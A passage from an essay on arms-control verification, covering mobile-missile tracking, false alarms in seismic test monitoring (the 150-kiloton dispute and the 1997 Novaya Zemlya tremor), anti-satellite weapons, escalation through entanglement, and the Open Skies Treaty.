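The owner of the missiles could hide them in tunnels, use the terrain, put decoys on the roads, or jam and hack the satellites. Press accepts that early AI systems were easy to fool, but expects them to improve as they train on more examples of missile and submarine movements. AI systems have become far more capable since either of them wrote. They should now be better at sorting images and finding patterns, but they can't locate a truck that no sensor has observed. Owners can also use AI to design better decoys and less predictable routes.

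Submarines are the strongest counterexample to the claim that everything can be found. Schelling hoped that submarines would remain undetectable on both sides, even though each navy had to keep looking for ways to find them. Press warns against too much confidence in them. At times during the Cold War, he writes, the United States tracked and trailed all Soviet submarines, and Moscow often did not know how vulnerable its fleet was. He recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile forces, so that no single discovery exposes them all. He and Lieber also accept that many countries could make their forces much more survivable if they had enough time and reason.

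Uncertainty protects the defender too. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 20 mobile launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 36 percent chance of finding them all. A launcher it misses might destroy a city. Press himself stresses that missing even a few weapons could be catastrophic, which is a good reason to doubt that a leader would order such a strike in ordinary times. That reason is weaker in a war, when a leader may believe the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons anyway.

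A tracking system could cause trouble even if it worked poorly, because the country being tracked would have to consider that it might work, or might soon. Chyba worries that such a country would plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or would jam satellites in a crisis and make the other side think a nuclear strike was coming. Decoys would be safer because they make a first strike harder without threatening anyone, but they would make the missiles harder to count for an agreement. The MX plan was meant to avoid this problem by confining each missile and its decoys to one small area.

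### How much of the danger comes from the treaty?

For missiles in silos, treaty monitoring adds very little, and the growing threat comes from more accurate weapons.

A treaty can reveal more about mobile missiles. With garrison limits, an attacker knows where to look in peacetime, and repeated displays and notifications may help it learn how the force operates. Press describes peacetime observation of routes, patrol areas and communications as an important part of how the United States hunts mobile targets. Most of that observation would happen without a treaty, but a rule that brings launchers back to the same places makes it easier.

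A reliable count can also help an attacker directly. If a treaty confirms that a country has exactly 20 launchers, an attacker that has found 20 knows it can stop looking. Without the count, it would have to worry about a twenty-first. The same count reassures rivals that the country has no hidden force, so the risk is hard to separate from the benefit. The risk probably matters little for a large arsenal, where an attacker can't realistically hope to find everything, and more for a small one.

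The danger that the treaty creates depends mostly on how long information about the missiles' locations stays accurate. The MX clusters and START I's displays allowed the missiles to move again after the count, so that information soon lost its value. Requiring continuous tracking of every mobile missile would create a much greater risk, as would electronic tags that anyone could read from a distance.

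Inspection rules can't restrict private satellites or a rival's better software, but an agreement could limit surveillance itself. Chyba points out that countries can easily verify the number and orbits of each other's satellites, so they could agree not to build constellations large enough to follow mobile missiles everywhere. The United States would have to give up the prospect of destroying some of those missiles before launch, and he expects it would be difficult to persuade Washington to do so. Commercial constellations would make the limit harder to define, because satellites launched to photograph farms can also photograph missile bases.

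## False alarms and disputed evidence of cheating

A sensor that can find a hidden missile also records many harmless things, and analysts must decide which matter. If they are wrong, a country that is complying with an agreement can appear to be cheating. The best-documented cases come from nuclear testing, where seismologists had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes and legal explosions from illegal ones.

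### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitoring system examines 1,000 events, of which 10 are violations. It raises an alarm for 95 percent of the violations and 5 percent of the innocent events. On average, that produces 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16 percent of the alarms are correct. This share is low even though the system is wrong about only 5 percent of events, because there are 99 innocent events for every violation.

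A second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's.

| Result | Violations | Innocent events | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two sensors both raise an alarm | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| The first raises an alarm, the second does not | 0.5 | 47.0 | 1% |

When the sensors disagree, the two results cancel out and the chance of a violation returns to the original 1 percent. A system that waits for both alarms misses almost 10 percent of violations instead of 5 percent. It is also hard to ensure that the sensors' errors are independent. If the same peculiarity of the local rock triggers both sensors, the second alarm adds no information.

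Greater sensitivity can make the problem worse. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a network that detects smaller events has many more of them to explain. If the system in the example picked up 10,000 events, still including only 10 violations, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. Small events are also harder to interpret. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that a network can always detect weaker signals than it can identify, and that mine blasts resemble nuclear tests more closely than earthquakes do. Analysts can rule out the obvious cases first. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep to be explosions or in implausible places. The same calculation would apply to software that sorted AI training runs into permitted and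 forbidden ones.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. Seismometers around the world could easily detect explosions that large, but measuring their size was harder.

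Seismologists first work out an explosion's magnitude, M, from the strength of its seismic waves. They then convert it to a yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula of this kind:

M = A + B log Y

Seismologists find A and B, the constants that relate an explosion's magnitude to its yield, from explosions whose yield they already know. The American government mostly used its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits the waves more strongly. The same bomb therefore produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher in Kazakhstan.

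The government kept its value of the slope, B, secret, but 0.75 is a reasonable figure. With that value and a difference of 0.35 units, the Nevada formula overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

American scientists had seen the Nevada formula overestimate a yield before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Even so, when the treaty's limit took effect, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields far above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge.

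In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The panel in effect preferred making a false accusation to missing a violation. On the figures above, a 150-kiloton test would still look like one of about 260 kilotons after half the correction.

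Some critics thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests once estimated at around 300 kilotons had become legal because the Carter administration changed its assumptions. It also pointed out that most of the suspicious tests came from one part of the Kazakh site, but an error caused by the local rock would produce the same pattern.

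Through the 1980s, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number exceeded it. Random error would produce such estimates even if both countries complied. If a method is accurate to within a factor of two, 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more.

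Officials also described the uncertainty misleadingly. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the chance of three such tests in a row all measuring that low was about 1 in 64,000.

Those odds apply only to random error. If the United States had overcorrected for the rock, it would have underestimated every Soviet test, and Moscow could have exploited that if it knew. The remedy was to measure some explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted the measurements. The sceptics had a point, because the treaty gave the United States no independent way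 to check the yields Moscow would supply.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the result by about 50 kilotons, and the method could not measure secret tests because someone had to install the cable beforehand.

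In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. American officials said the true yield was clearly below it, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated margin of error, so it didn't show a violation, but it made the United States appear to have exceeded the limit, as the Soviet Union had appeared to for years.

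The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the measurements made on site. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

In February 1990, the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, with new rules that allowed both seismic and on-site measurement. The treaty was ratified in December.

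The two main accounts of this dispute are not independent of each other. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban. But Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with different interests, also found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

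### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

By 1997 the United States and Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. On 16 August of that year, seismometers detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Russia's Arctic test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. Two days later, the CIA circulated a secret alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) describes how the White House called an interagency meeting within two days of the alert, and how American diplomats complained to the Russian ambassador in Washington and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. At the end of August the story reached the press, and the administration confirmed that it knew of an event with "explosive characteristics".

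The tremor had actually occurred under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Accounts differ on how misleading the first data were. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), by the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, reports that initial analysis at the treaty's trial data centre left open the possibility that the tremor was on land and had produced signals like those of an explosion. But Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, write that the centre's computers had placed it at sea, close to the final estimate of its location, within about an hour.

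The treaty network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of action that day. Richards and Kim used records from a nearby station in Finland, which let them compare the tremor with a Soviet nuclear test from 1990. Earthquakes and explosions both send out compression waves, which arrive first, and slower shear waves. The gap between the two arrivals was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the nuclear test, so the tremor must have been farther from the station than the test site was. Its compression waves were also weak relative to its shear waves, which is typical of an earthquake because two blocks of rock slide past each other. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, which is also common after earthquakes.

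Officials were slower to reach this conclusion. By mid-September, according to Nilsen (1997), a secret Air Force study had found that the event was most likely a small earthquake, but the White House said it was still undecided. The CIA's director then asked four outside experts to review the evidence. On 4 November the agency announced their finding that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, though it said the seismic data were not enough to tell whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

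The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. These experiments help explain the mistake. Russia has said that such experiments release no nuclear energy, which would make them legal, but they use much of the same equipment as a nuclear test. To an analyst, the activity at the site and the tremor presumably looked like independent evidence of a single explosion, but they were unrelated. Russia's atomic energy ministry added to the confusion by denying that anything was happening at the site.

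President Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate on 23 September, while the accusation was unresolved. A Russian spokesman had already suggested that the charge was connected to the ratification debate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. There is no good evidence that anyone invented the alarm to influence the debate, but both sides could use it. Richards and Kim thought the episode showed that seismologists could monitor the site down to magnitude 3, equivalent to about a twentieth of a kiloton if nobody muffled the explosion. The CIA's panel thought it showed how hard it was to identify very small tests.

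The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Federation of American Scientists called the CIA's part in the false allegation damaging, but the allegation probably did not decide the vote. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, told senators that the United States would suffer if it gave up all testing while others tested at levels too low to detect, an argument that did not depend on the tremor.

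### Who decides what is adequate?

Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Scientists can estimate the smallest test a network will detect and how often it will raise a false alarm. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as they did when they argued in 1963 over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

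Her argument could be right even if everyone was honest about the science. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which may make the low-frequency seismic signal up to 70 times weaker. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this impractical above 10 kilotons but possible for smaller tests, especially in salt. Opponents of a complete ban could stress how little a seismometer might pick up, while supporters could stress the difficulty of digging the cavity in secret and the consequences of being caught. Both sides had some evidence, but neither could prove that its standard was right.

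The United States also came to demand more accurate verification of the 150-kiloton limit. In the 1970s, the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted measurements that could be wrong by a factor of two. They reasoned that repeated cheating would show up and that a single oversized test would gain Moscow little. By the late 1980s, the Reagan administration was asking for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX. It had one respectable military reason: newer Soviet warheads were smaller, so a test of 300 to 450 kilotons would now be more useful. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX precisely because it could not help verify a complete ban, and the longer negotiators spent on it, the easier a ban would be to resist. Gaffney himself opposed a test ban, so he had no obvious reason to make this up.

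### Did more data settle the disputes?

More data resolved the scientific questions. The joint experiment compared the seismic estimates with measurements made beside the bomb, and the Finnish records showed that the 1997 tremor did not occur at the test site. Both are examples of the second sensor in the calculation above, since they did not share the first sensor's weaknesses.

It is less clear that data ended the political disputes. The Alaskan explosion revealed the error in the formula 23 years before the joint experiment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing, but the White House refused. A year later the administration told Congress that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", while complaining that there was too little data to show how accurate seismic estimates were. Better relations with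 Moscow probably did as much as the experiment to get the treaty ratified. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on several treaty ratifications, recommends presenting the technical issues before they become part of the final political fight.

Timing was also a problem in 1997. The White House acted within four days, but the best seismic evidence took weeks to assemble. Officials could have asked Moscow for an explanation without first telling one another that a test was probable.

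Neither dispute seems to have brought war any closer. The United States made its accusations in diplomatic protests and reports to Congress, and there is no sign that either country put forces on alert because of them. A government that suspected an illegal test had time to investigate, because a new warhead takes years to develop. The disputes did damage trust and the treaties. The 150-kiloton limit went unratified for 14 years after it took effect, although both countries kept observing it. In 1997 Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

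Doubtful evidence was more dangerous in Iraq, where Washington was already considering an invasion and the inspectors had little time to resolve the doubts.

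## When the monitoring system itself becomes a target

Seismologists had weeks to work out what had happened under the Kara Sea in 1997. A government whose missile-warning satellite stopped working during a crisis would have far less time, because a long-range missile can arrive in about half an hour.

Many military satellites have several uses. A camera used to count missile silos for a treaty can also help an air force choose targets. An infrared sensor used to record missile tests can also warn of a nuclear attack and help defend troops against conventional missiles. An opponent who destroys a satellite to stop one of these uses stops all of them. The owner knows that the satellite has failed, but may not know why, or which use the opponent wanted to stop.

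### Which satellites each side wanted to destroy

Soviet leaders objected to satellite photography before there were any treaties for satellites to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, by Milton Leitenberg, records that in February 1963 the Soviet defence minister gave his forces the task of combating reconnaissance from space. In the United States, Army general James Gavin had urged the Senate in 1957 to support a weapon that could keep foreign satellites from observing American territory. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, opposed such weapons, arguing that the United States needed satellites far more than the Soviet Union, which could learn most of what it wanted from the American press.

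The first American anti-satellite weapons were nuclear-armed missiles, in service from 1964 to 1975. Officials justified them mainly as a defence against nuclear bombs in orbit, which the Soviet Union never deployed as a standing force.

In October 1968, the Soviet Union began testing an interceptor that flew close to a satellite and sprayed it with pellets. It carried out 20 tests by the end of 1983 but never admitted that the programme existed, so the intended targets can only be inferred. The tests took place at altitudes below 1,000 kilometres, where American reconnaissance satellites flew. The interceptor could not reach the warning and communications satellites at 36,000 kilometres. It also had to wait for its target's orbit to pass over the launch site, so destroying a whole group of satellites might have taken weeks.

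The Soviet Union tested its anti-satellite weapon in orbits that most closely matched those of Chinese satellites, often after Chinese launches. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, the weapon's most likely purpose against the United States was to deny it the use of satellites in a war. The satellites that checked arms agreements were within range, but there is no evidence that Moscow built the weapon to stop that monitoring.

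American officials disagreed about how dangerous the Soviet interceptor was. In 1978 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, said that the "Russians can kill us in space" (Bateman, 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*). But General Lew Allen told a Senate committee that the interceptor had "a very questionable operational capability".

The American motive is much better documented. In 1976 a panel of White House advisers concluded that the United States urgently needed a weapon against a few Soviet satellites, above all those that located American warships and passed their positions to Soviet ships and submarines armed with long-range missiles. *Memorandum From the Deputy Chief of the Office of Assistant Director (Smith)* summarises the findings. The panel called the ability to respond in kind to the Soviet interceptor "a fortuitous benefit" rather than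 the basis of its case.

President Ford approved the weapon on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office. His order, published by the U.S. State Department as *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*, called for an interceptor that could disable six to ten important Soviet satellites within a week, and a separate means of jamming satellites, including those in high orbits. He also said the United States would keep stressing its promise not to interfere with national technical means, and that the threatening satellites fell outside current treaties.

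This distinction was clearer in law than in practice. The panel had said that photographic satellites, which counted silos, might become targets in some circumstances. Some intelligence officials also feared that an American weapon would provoke Moscow into interfering with American reconnaissance satellites, even in peacetime. Ford's order kept the jamming programme secret to avoid prompting Soviet interference with American eavesdropping satellites.

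### The talks of 1978 and 1979

In March 1977, President Carter proposed negotiations to ban attacks on satellites. His advisers then drafted terms that would ban testing and using anti-satellite weapons, but would ban jamming only in peacetime and let both sides keep testing jammers. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* notes that Carter wrote "seems in conflict" in the margin.

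The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979 and in Vienna that spring. Their hardest dispute was over a Soviet proposal to allow attacks on satellites that committed "hostile acts". In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State*, the American negotiator, Buchheim (1979), described a long argument about it on 4 May.

Buchheim wanted both countries to promise not to damage, destroy or move each other's satellites, whatever the satellites were doing. His Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, replied that a country might have only minutes to stop a dangerous satellite, while leaving the treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim found it hard to imagine a satellite that could suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland with one bite". If Moscow started building one, he said, Washington would know in time to discuss it.

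Two weeks later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Either side could attack a satellite simply by claiming to be the victim of a hostile act.

Vance was right about the loophole, but Khlestov, like Ford, thought that what a satellite did could make it a legitimate target. Khlestov also asked what a country could do about a threatening satellite if it couldn't damage or move it. Buchheim refused to give examples, possibly because the American jamming programme was secret.

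The talks faced other obstacles. Moscow did not want to protect Chinese or NATO satellites and wanted limits on the Space Shuttle. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle its launchers, although American officials doubted they could verify this. The Pentagon was also reluctant to give up its own programme. The Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, argue that American diplomats were in effect asking for concessions without offering equivalent ones.

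The two governments put the talks aside while they waited for the Senate to ratify SALT II, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any prospect of resuming them. The Soviet Union began testing again in April 1980.

On 13 September 1985, the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, P78-1, with an ASM-135 missile, according to The Black Vault (2015), a website that publishes government documents. Congress had been trying to restrain the programme. The Senate had voted 91 to 0 to require the president to certify, before any test against a target in space, that he was seeking a ban in good faith. The House had voted in 1984 to prohibit such tests. The 1985 test broke no promise to Moscow because the target was American, but the same missile could also threaten Soviet satellites in low orbits, including those that photographed American silos.

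### What the non-interference promise covered

The United States and the Soviet Union first promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's national technical means. Later nuclear arms treaties, including New START with Russia, repeated the promise. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, an essay first published by *Foreign Affairs*, explains that neither side would destroy, degrade or otherwise obstruct the satellites and sensors that the other needed to check compliance.

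The promise protected satellites according to their purpose, but the treaties never listed which satellites it covered. The 1976 panel thought many American military satellites had no protection under it. What counted as interference was also unclear, and Ford asked his arms control agency to look for ways to clarify it. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused Moscow of breaking its commitments by jamming American satellites. Without an agreed definition of interference, even an accurate report of jamming could not settle whether it was a violation.

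The promise did not cover commercial satellites or China. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007. Interfering with satellites in peacetime would help any country hide an arms build-up, and Majalla lists this among the ways Russia or China might use anti-satellite weapons. They would then be attacking satellites because of the monitoring.

### What protection is left since New START

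New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. Washington had not replied when the treaty expired (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Later that month, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026). Even such an agreement would not have restored the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites unless the two governments explicitly included it.

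The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns that, now that New START has expired, analysts who saw a warning satellite go blind could suspect that an attack was under way. The treaty made peacetime interference a breach of a legal commitment and provided a joint commission where either side could raise a complaint. Analysts might have suspected an attack even then, since an enemy that had decided on war could have broken that commitment.

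Some older commitments survive. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty has its own non-interference clause and renews itself every five years unless one side gives notice, which neither is known to have done. The clause covers the sensors used to check the 150-kiloton limit, so it would be a weak basis for protecting a missile-warning satellite. A 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war deals with warning systems more directly. It requires the two countries to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with these systems if there is a risk of nuclear war.

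The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is broader and vaguer. According to *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, the superpowers understood it to protect satellites used for warning and verification but not those used for aggression. The status of a satellite used for both is therefore open to argument.

The Moscow Times (2026) reported that, hours after New START expired, the Pentagon said the United States and Russia would resume the high-level military talks they suspended in 2021. The talks give their officers a way to ask about a damaged satellite, but they do not bar either side from interfering with satellites.

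### How losing a satellite could start a nuclear war

Analysts use the word "entanglement" for the ways in which nuclear and ordinary military forces overlap. The Carnegie Endowment includes missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, bases that support both kinds of force, and non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or their command systems. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, makes an argument about command systems that runs roughly as follows:

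1. Some satellites and other command systems support both nuclear and conventional operations.
2. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly damage them, even in space or far from the fighting.
3. In a conventional war, the enemy would have good military reasons to do so.
4. The country under attack might not know that the enemy's aims were limited.
5. It could then feel pressure to escalate, perhaps by using nuclear weapons.
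6. A conventional war could therefore become nuclear even if neither side intended it.

Acton's main example is American early-warning satellites. China or Russia might attack them to weaken American defences against conventional missiles, but the United States would also lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

Acton describes three ways the pressure in the fifth step could arise. In the first, "misinterpreted warning", the United States would mistake a strike meant to help win the conventional war for the start of a nuclear one. The second, the "damage-limitation window", is a fear of losing the chance to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. A country that expected to lose the systems it needed to destroy or intercept enemy missiles might use them while it still could. The third is ordinary crisis instability, the fear of a first strike that Schelling described.

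The third premise, that an enemy would accept the danger of attacking warning satellites, might be wrong. Smith's memorandum took for granted that the United States would not attack Soviet warning satellites indiscriminately. But restraint is easier to expect when a satellite only warns of nuclear attack. If it also helps shoot down the attacker's conventional missiles, the attacker gives up a military advantage by leaving it alone.

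The third and fourth premises are also in some tension. If everyone expects warning satellites to be early targets in a conventional war, losing one is only weak evidence that a nuclear attack is coming. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 percent, and an enemy planning one would disable the satellite 80 percent of the time. If the satellite would otherwise fail only 1 percent of the time, its loss raises the chance of a nuclear attack to about 45 percent. If it would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of being hit because of a conventional war, its loss raises the chance only to about 1.6 percent.

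Judging by these numbers, which are invented, misinterpretation seems most dangerous before a war or at its very beginning. Some risk remains later, because a nuclear attack would presumably be more likely during a war even before the satellite was lost, and a government without its satellite would have less evidence with which to correct a mistake. The government could also fear being unable to limit damage even if it understood the enemy's motive perfectly.

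Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa questioned the wider theory in a paper for the Atlantic Council (2021). One reason for doubt is that states already placed nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War, and no nuclear war followed (Peczeli and Bahney, 2021). But the superpowers never fought each other directly, so the Cold War did not test what would happen if one of them began destroying the other's command systems. Leaders would have a very strong reason to avoid a nuclear exchange, which makes the outcome Acton fears unlikely in any one crisis, but his argument requires only that entanglement make it more likely than it would be if the systems were separate.

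### Proposed remedies

A country can take some steps without an agreement. Acton (2018) recommends that governments start by making their own officials and officers aware of the danger. Someone choosing targets for a conventional war may not realise that a radar or satellite also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

Countries can also use more satellites, so that losing one matters less. In 1976 the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 333* noted that the United States was relying on fewer, larger and more sophisticated satellites just as the Soviet threat to them was growing. Private companies have since launched constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. These constellations are harder to disable, but they also make it easier to search for mobile missiles.

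In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose that the United States, Russia and China agree on keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites, which include important warning and communications systems. A foreign spacecraft that stays close to a satellite could attack it with little notice. If the spacecraft had to cross a keep-out zone first, the satellite's owner would have more time to move the satellite or demand an explanation. The zones would also make false alarms less likely, because there would be fewer harmless approaches.

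Countries can track each other's satellites, so a violation should be visible. The zones would not prevent jamming, hacking or ground-based laser attacks. The proposal is also for a political commitment rather than a treaty, and Acton and colleagues describe China as the most sceptical of the three governments about arms control.

The essay republished by Majalla proposes a broader measure, a global ban on peacetime interference with government and commercial satellites. Cheap sensors on new satellites would help an international body establish whether interference had taken place. The essay concedes that the ban would almost certainly be unenforceable in wartime, when satellites would be tempting targets. The ban could still make an attack early in a crisis a clearer sign of hostile intent, which would help identify an aggressor but could also harden the victim's response.

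The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes restoring the non-interference promise as part of an interim agreement between the United States and Russia. Satellites would check compliance with New START's old limits, and each side would expose weapons for them to photograph. This would be less intrusive than on-site inspections, but both countries would lose more if someone interfered with the satellites, because they would have no inspectors to fall back on.

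### The attempt against the chemical weapons inspectors

An inspection body can also be a target because of what it knows or is about to find. Iraqi intelligence read faxes that UNSCOM's inspectors thought were secure. In October 2018, the Dutch government announced that it had stopped a Russian attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which verifies the global ban on those weapons. It said it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers that April. Russia denied the accusation and said the men had been on a routine visit.

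The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and investigating a reported chemical attack in Syria, whose government Russia supported. The timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. An intruder might have wanted to learn the findings early, identify the people behind them or find material to discredit them.

The satellites that the superpowers planned to attack were mostly valuable for fighting wars, whereas the OPCW was valuable to an intruder because of its inspection work. The danger also extends beyond the case under investigation, because member states give the organisation confidential information about their chemical plants. A company that expected a foreign intelligence service to read its declarations would have reason to reveal as little as possible. A body that collected reports from monitoring features in AI chips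 would face the same problem.

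## Limiting what inspectors and sensors can learn

Hackers can't steal information that inspectors never collected. Since the 1950s, negotiators have looked for ways to let inspectors learn whether a country is complying and very little else. The host needs the demonstrable control over information that Vaynman describes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, not just a promise that inspectors won't look too closely. This control is easiest to provide with a camera on an aircraft, harder with an X-ray machine aimed at a missile, and hardest with an instrument that examines a nuclear warhead.

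### Open Skies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet government, which could already learn a lot from the American press, rejected the idea as espionage.

The idea returned after the Cold War, when the United States, Russia and 32 other countries signed the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002. As the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021) explains, members could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of one another's territory at short notice to photograph military forces and industrial sites. Countries conducted the flights jointly, using only sensors of an agreed resolution. According to The Moscow Times, every member could also request copies of the pictures, so a country could see exactly what its visitors had photographed.

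American officials began to complain about Russia's Open Skies flights in the 2010s. In February 2015 Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the treaty "was designed for a different era", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). A year later Russia asked to replace its film cameras with digital ones. Brookings' *The case for open skies* quoted Stewart as saying that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" about American infrastructure. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, was less consistent. The Stimson Center quoted him as calling the treaty "a critical component" of Russian intelligence collection, but Inside Defense described him as untroubled by Congress members' worries about the new sensors.

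In May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He said Moscow appeared to be using images from the treaty's flights to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe, and he accused Russia of restricting flights over its own territory. The Heritage Foundation's *President Trump*, which urged the president to stay in the treaty for the time being, reported that Russia had kept flights 10 kilometres away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia since 2010 and had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres since 2014. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

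There is little public evidence for Pompeo's claim that Russia used the flights for targeting. Christopher Ford, a State Department official, declined to give details and conceded that the Russian practice was "not a violation per se", the Arms Control Association reported. Pompeo may still have been right, since military planners will use any good photograph they have. But Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the Navy's missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only incremental value for Russia. Russia could photograph fixed sites such as dams and power stations with its own satellites.

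The worry about digital cameras also seems overstated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, noted that the treaty's commission had reviewed and approved them and argued that they added no new capabilities. Digital pictures are easier to store and process than film, which may be what concerned Stewart, but the same resolution limit applied to both. The Russian Foreign Ministry denied that Russia was gaining a one-sided advantage and noted that other members flew over Russia almost every week.

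The members of the Open Skies Treaty had agreed on how sharp the pictures from its flights could be, but they had no basis for calling some of them irrelevant, and better camera rules could not have fixed that. The treaty's main purpose was to build confidence, as the State Department said in a statement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, so the flights did not have to answer any particular question about compliance. A picture of a power station was as legitimate as one of a tank regiment.

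### From any site to one factory gate

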